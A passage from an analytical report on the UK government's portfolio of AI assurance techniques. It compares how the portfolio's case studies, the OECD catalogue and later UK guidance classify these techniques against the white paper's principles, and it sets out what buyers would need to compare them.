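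When a case study links a technique to a principle, the link could mean that the technique is relevant to the principle, that it produces evidence about it, or that a particular system complies with it. For example, almost any check on the CV tool is relevant to accountability, but evidence about fairness requires a measurement, such as the impact ratio. To show compliance, the supplier would need a result for this tool and an agreed threshold for judging it.

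Some of the texts show only that a principle is relevant. In its entry on audits, Holistic AI argues that a company demonstrates accountability by volunteering for an audit, an argument that would apply equally to any audit in the portfolio. Part of the accountability text in its New York entry describes a review of internal controls that is optional for clients.

Other case studies describe real evidence. Resaro's regressions can show whether a student's gender or race changes the testimonial. Citadel AI's software breaks down a model's errors by gender, race and age, and can assess a system against ISO/IEC TR 24027, the bias standard that DSIT lists under fairness. This mapping is about as well supported as any, because a published standard connects the test with the principle. Holistic AI's impact ratios are also evidence, but the four-fifths threshold is American, and the Equality Act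 sets no such threshold.

None of the eleven entries shows that a system complies with a principle. Most describe a product or a method, so there is no particular system to judge. Resaro did test a particular tool. According to its entry, the tool made things up in a small proportion of testimonials and had trouble with local context, and changes to the product dealt with both problems. The entry doesn't report whether the regressions found any bias.

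A few contributors write as if they had shown compliance. Lumenova AI, for instance, states that its approach "ensures that AI systems do not perpetuate any existing biases", but it describes measuring a range of fairness metrics, and measuring a bias does not remove it.

DSIT has varied in how strongly it links assurance techniques to the principles. In the white paper, it wrote that techniques and standards would let organisations demonstrate that their systems were in line with the principles, which is a claim about compliance. In the launch announcement and the guidance page, it made the weaker claim that the mapping illustrates the techniques' "potential role". These entries support only the weaker claim.

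### The case for a loose mapping

DSIT had good reason not to go further, because it had left the interpretation of the principles to regulators and expected their answers to differ. For example, fairness might depend on the Financial Conduct Authority's rules in insurance and on equality law in recruitment. DSIT told regulators to decide where fairness was relevant, "which it may not always be". The principles can also conflict, such as when an auditor needs sensitive personal data to find out whether a system is fair. If DSIT had ruled in 2023 that a certain bias audit satisfied the fairness principle, it would have pre-empted the regulators.

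Contributors face the same uncertainty. Advai admits in another entry, *Regulatory Aligned AI Deployment Framework*, that its approach is "fundamentally" subjective, with no metric or evidence to show that an organisation has selected the correct regulations. A label in the portfolio is unlikely to settle which regulations apply if a specialist firm can't be sure.

This argument justifies leaving out verdicts on compliance, but not mixing relevance with evidence. DSIT could have asked each contributor what the technique measures under each principle, and accepted "nothing" as an answer, without needing regulators to interpret the principles first.

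techUK took the opposite route in a separate paper on putting the principles into practice. It starts with each principle and explains its implications, then lists techniques and standards that could help, followed by real cases. This order suits a company that already knows which outcome it is worried about. It also means that the author has to find something for every principle, including contestability, while a contributor to the portfolio can leave one out without anyone noticing.

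### The principles since 2023

The Conservative government that published the white paper expected that the principles might later gain some legal weight, through a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to them. Even under that duty, a regulator could have concluded that a principle required no action in its field. The government left office in July 2024 without introducing the duty, and its Labour successor had not introduced one by the end of 2025.

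The principles remain guidance, though they are sometimes worded more firmly than their legal status would suggest. The UK Government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, for example, says it is "essential" that employers' use of AI adheres to them.

The UK Government now has a longer list of principles for its own use of AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025), written for civil servants, sets out ten. The white paper's five principles appear as headings in the Playbook's section on ethics, some with new names, such as "Fairness, bias and discrimination". The section adds a sixth heading, on societal wellbeing and the public good, which is closer to what some of the respondents had asked for in 2022. In *How do we test and assure AI in government* (September 2025), the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) described a testing framework for the public sector as aligned with the "AI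 Playbook and principles", which most likely means the Playbook's ten.

The portfolio has kept the white paper's five principles, which were still the only values in the principle filter on its search page in spring 2026. A civil servant working from the Playbook therefore has to match the Playbook's list of principles to the portfolio's.

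## How the OECD catalogue and later UK guidance classify the same techniques

Some of the portfolio's case studies also appear in the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a larger collection run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. DSIT refers readers to the catalogue from the portfolio's guidance page. The catalogue covers almost anything that could make AI more trustworthy, from software to staff workshops, and sorts its entries into technical, procedural and educational tools.

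These are also the three values of the portfolio's approach filter, so the OECD's definitions are probably the best guide to what DSIT means by them. Technical tools address issues such as bias, robustness and security. Procedural tools give guidance on operations and processes, and educational tools prepare the people who build AI systems or are affected by them. Some techniques don't fit neatly into one category. The OECD lists certification under technical tools and process certification under procedural ones, so a certificate for the CV tool and a certificate for its supplier's management could be classified differently.

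The OECD also automatically collects popular GitHub repositories. ChatGPT fills in fields such as the lifecycle stage and the intended users, and the OECD reviews them. The OECD removes entries that nobody has updated for two years, a rule that DSIT's guidance page doesn't have.

The OECD gives inconsistent accounts of how much it checks submissions. It says its Secretariat vets them for accuracy and objectivity, but in a disclaimer on the same page it says the tools "are not vetted or endorsed". When it announced its partnership with the portfolio, probably in 2024, it called the British entries "vetted use cases". A reader could easily conclude that the OECD and the portfolio's publisher both endorse the listed techniques, but neither does.

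### One entry in both collections

Advai's *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques* is a case study about stress-testing. Advai gives a model difficult or manipulated inputs to find where it fails, and uses the results to set limits on how an organisation should use the model. The OECD republished the case study under the same title.

| Part of the entry | On GOV.UK | In the OECD catalogue | Change |
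|---|---|---|---|
| Description | "Background & Description" | Same text, no heading | Kept |
| UK principles | Texts on four of the five | None | Lost |
| Reasons | "Why we took this approach" | Same text, no heading | Kept |
| Benefits | "Benefits to the organisation using the technique" | "Benefits of using the tool in this use case" | Renamed |
| Limitations | "Limitations of the approach" | "Shortcomings of using the tool in this use case" | Renamed |
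| People affected, target users, country of origin | No headings | A heading for each | Added |

The OECD version omits the text on the UK principles but links back to the full entry. The OECD also left out the Alan Turing Institute's texts on four principles when it republished the institute's entry on national security. The OECD's version of *Assurance of Computer Vision AI in the Security Industry*, a second Advai entry, has no texts on the principles either.

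OECD readers miss some practical advice from Advai, which proposes under accountability that one manager should be responsible for setting a model's limits. The missing text on fairness is less useful. In it, Advai argues that an organisation's objectives naturally include fairness, and gives "preventing bias-free models" as an example. Advai presumably meant the opposite, and the GOV.UK entry still contains the error.

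The OECD's new headings also fit two entries badly. The OECD defines a use case as a user's account of working with a tool, and it lists Advai's entry as a use case of *Advai Versus*, Advai's testing software. But Advai sells the software, and its entry names no customer or particular system. Listing the entry as a use case makes its general remarks about limitations look like findings from one job. The OECD lists the Turing entry as a tool with no use cases yet, although the entry begins with the words "This case study".

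"Impacted stakeholders" could be the most useful field the OECD adds, because none of the portfolio's six filters covers the people an AI system affects. The record for the Turing entry also has headings for geographical scope and required skills. Neither record has a heading for the type of technique, so a bias audit and a certification could look alike. The Turing entry's tags make up for this only a little, because they mix "data assurance", one of the portfolio's technique labels, with properties such as "robustness" and "safety".

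### Six techniques in the 2024 guidance

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a beginner's guide published eight months after the portfolio opened, describes six techniques and presents them as a sample. All six are among the portfolio's eleven types, but the guide defines some of them differently.

| Portfolio type | In the 2024 guide | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Yes | Covers bias, privacy and misuse as well as risks to the organisation |
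| Impact assessment | Yes | Adds "algorithmic" as an optional part of the name |
| Bias audit | Yes | Same definition |
| Compliance audit | Yes | Leaves out the specialised types, such as regulatory inspection |
| Conformity assessment | Yes | Adds that it often includes performance testing |
| Formal verification | Yes | "Often" uses mathematical proof, where the portfolio requires mathematical methods |
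| Performance testing | Not separately | Mentioned as a way to evaluate models, and as part of conformity assessment |
| Certification | Not separately | Mentioned as part of conformity assessment |
| Impact evaluation | No | |
| Data assurance | Not as a technique | The guide has advice on handling data |
| Assurance warranty | No | |

The wider definition of risk assessment brings it closer to impact assessment. A risk assessment of the CV tool would now cover bias against applicants as well as harm to the retailer, so the same workshop could produce both documents.

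The guide may also explain why the portfolio's lifecycle table marks conformity assessment for systems already in use. In the guide's worked example, a technology company pays an accredited body to certify its products at the start and then "on an ongoing basis", which could include yearly assessments of products already in use.

The guide's example for formal verification is less helpful because it sounds more like performance testing, which isn't on the guide's list. In the example, a consultancy uses mathematical methods to check a bank's updated mortgage model, and the result is supposed to be a "quantifiable measurement" of how the model functions.

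The guide also has a short table that matches a company's aim with a technique, a provider and a criterion. For example, a company that wants to show that its AI systems comply with data protection law could have a third party carry out a compliance audit against the UK GDPR. The portfolio has no set field for the provider or the criterion.

### What firms call these techniques

For DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study of the UK market, the consultancy DG Cities surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries and interviewed 30 more. Their familiarity with the techniques varied widely:

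| Technique | Familiar to |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 98% |
| Performance testing | 94% |
| Compliance audit | 94% |
| Bias audit | 62% |
| Conformity assessment | 61% |
| Red teaming | 35% |

The highest figures are for terms businesses already used before AI. A manager who has filled in a risk assessment for a warehouse may well recognise the term without knowing what an AI risk assessment involves. Even so, it is odd that the government's beginner's guide included an entry for conformity assessment but left out performance testing, which far more people knew.

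Interviewees from different sectors also used different names for the whole activity. Those working on connected and automated vehicles talked about "trustworthy" or "responsible" AI, while those in recruitment were more familiar with "ethical AI". Those in financial services preferred "AI risk management" and "AI governance" to "AI assurance". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also uses "AI risk management", so British banks may find its vocabulary more familiar than the UK government's.

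In the survey, 31% of respondents cited the lack of international standardisation as a barrier to understanding the terminology. This was the most common barrier, and a British glossary alone would not remove it. Between 25% and 26% cited each of four others, including unclear definitions and the lack of a UK standard.

DSIT proposed a Terminology Tool for Responsible AI, which would define the main terms used in the UK and elsewhere and explain how they relate. It had started work on the tool with NIST and the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. DSIT thought it unlikely that everyone would adopt standard language soon, so the tool was meant to help people translate between terms in the meantime. DSIT also planned an AI Assurance Platform to host the portfolio alongside its other guidance. The terminology tool is not among the actions DSIT announced in its roadmap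 the following September.

### Frameworks from 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, CDDO presented a public-sector testing framework that starts from the properties of a system. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, by the Cross-Government Testing Community, lists 21 "quality attributes", such as fairness, security and maintainability, and shows in which of seven lifecycle phases a team should consider each one. The portfolio's technique names appear under these attributes as ways to test them. For fairness, for example, the community recommends bias audits, tests for skewed data and a check of outcomes against equality law.

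The community's examples for the data-preparation phase include checking the ratio of men to women in the training data, which the portfolio's lifecycle table leaves out of bias audits. The community also gives separate advice on generative AI and AI agents, neither of which is an option in the portfolio's filters. But none of the 21 attributes is contestability or redress, the principle that the case studies also cover least. The community uses "assurance" more narrowly than DSIT does. For the community, testing produces evidence, evaluation interprets it, and assurance is the resulting confidence, whereas DSIT's definition of assurance includes measurement.

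DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) classifies ways to show the quality of assurance providers. DSIT considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms, although CDEI had dropped accreditation from its own list of techniques. DSIT chose to start with the professionals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two options. The roadmap gives risk assessments, bias audits and performance testing as examples of processes, but it uses "certification" differently from how the portfolio usually does. A certificate under this scheme would cover the auditor or the audit method, and certifying AI products is outside the roadmap's scope.

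The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published in September 2026 for public bodies, is organised by risk. A team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplies the two scores. If a department used the CV tool and rated unfair rejection of women at 4 for both, the result would be 16 out of 25. The toolkit's nine risk categories don't include the portfolio's technique types, but all five of the white paper's principles are recognisable in them. Four principles have a category each, while safety, security and robustness is spread over three. One of those three covers people and the environment, so it includes environmental effects, which the principles omit.

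| Document | Sorts mainly by | Portfolio's technique names | White paper's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to AI assurance, 2024 | Technique | Six of eleven | All five, as goals |
| Public-sector testing framework, 2025 | System property, then lifecycle stage | As ways to test a property | Partly; no contestability |
| Third-party assurance roadmap, 2025 | Route to a trustworthy provider | As examples | Not used for sorting |
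| AI Risk Management Toolkit, 2026 | Risk | Not used for sorting | All five, as risk categories |

A team could use the toolkit to find a risk, the testing framework to choose what to test, and the portfolio to see how somebody else did it. But the team would have to work out the matching term itself at each step.

### What a buyer would need to compare techniques

Shaw's (2026) keynote for a software engineering conference, *Correctness, confidence, and context*, described a similar problem in software generally. She argued that engineers struggle to make principled choices between assurance techniques because nobody describes them in a consistent, comparable way. She proposed a "field guide", an open-ended catalogue with the same fields for every technique, and suggested eight fields: the properties analysed, the information needed, the skill needed, cost, scalability, coverage, confidence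 in the results, and the stage of development.

Buyers would start with the properties they care about and how sure they need to be of each. For every property, Shaw would record a value, its credibility and its source. The retailer could enter a required impact ratio of at least 0.8 and a measured ratio of 0.75, marking the measurement as highly credible and the bias audit as its source. It could then use the field guide to see how much confidence its budget would buy, or how much the confidence it needs would cost.

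Shaw's eight fields don't include the assessor's independence, which a buyer of AI assurance would want to know about. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue that assessors from outside the team that builds and deploys a system have fewer conflicts of interest, although they may have less access to its data. *Tools for trustworthy AI*, the report behind the OECD's catalogue, was explicitly meant to help compare tools. It comes close to covering independence with a field for a tool's origin, whose options include academia, trade unions and the private sector. That field would separate a university from a company, but a developer checking its own system and an independent auditor could both be "private sector".

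| What a buyer needs to know | Does the portfolio record it? | Advai's entry on operational boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Property tested | Partly, through the labels and the description | Robustness: the conditions under which a model fails |
| Strength of evidence | No set field; sometimes under limitations | Calls the method "the gold standard" and admits it isn't exhaustive, but gives no results |
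| Cost | No set field | Needs experts and repeated evaluation; no price or number of days |
| Independence of the assessor | No set field; sometimes in the description | Unclear whether Advai or the customer runs the tests |

These gaps are defensible because DSIT built the portfolio to make techniques known rather than rank them. Comparing them well would also be hard. DSIT noted in its roadmap that assurance firms often tailor their services to the customer, so a single price could mislead. Suppliers would probably rate their own evidence generously, and publishing those ratings on a government website could do more harm than omitting them.

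Evidence that a technique works is scarce. According to Kim and colleagues, most existing approaches to evaluating AI have not been empirically tested for usability or effectiveness. They tried their own framework on two real systems, a document-tagging tool at a company and a housing tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts, but still describe their findings as early. techUK's *One year on* (2026) argues that without common benchmarks and metrics, buyers can't easily verify providers' claims or compare them. The new Centre for AI Measurement, which NPL leads, is supposed to supply such measures.

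But DSIT also lists people involved in buying AI among the portfolio's intended readers, and they usually have to choose between techniques. DSIT could ask every contributor who carries out the technique, who pays them, what access they need and roughly how many days the work takes. Recording these facts would not rank the techniques, so it would not require common benchmarks or judgements about quality. The retailer would still not know which bias audit was best, but it could rule out any that it couldn't afford or that the tool's own supplier would carry out.
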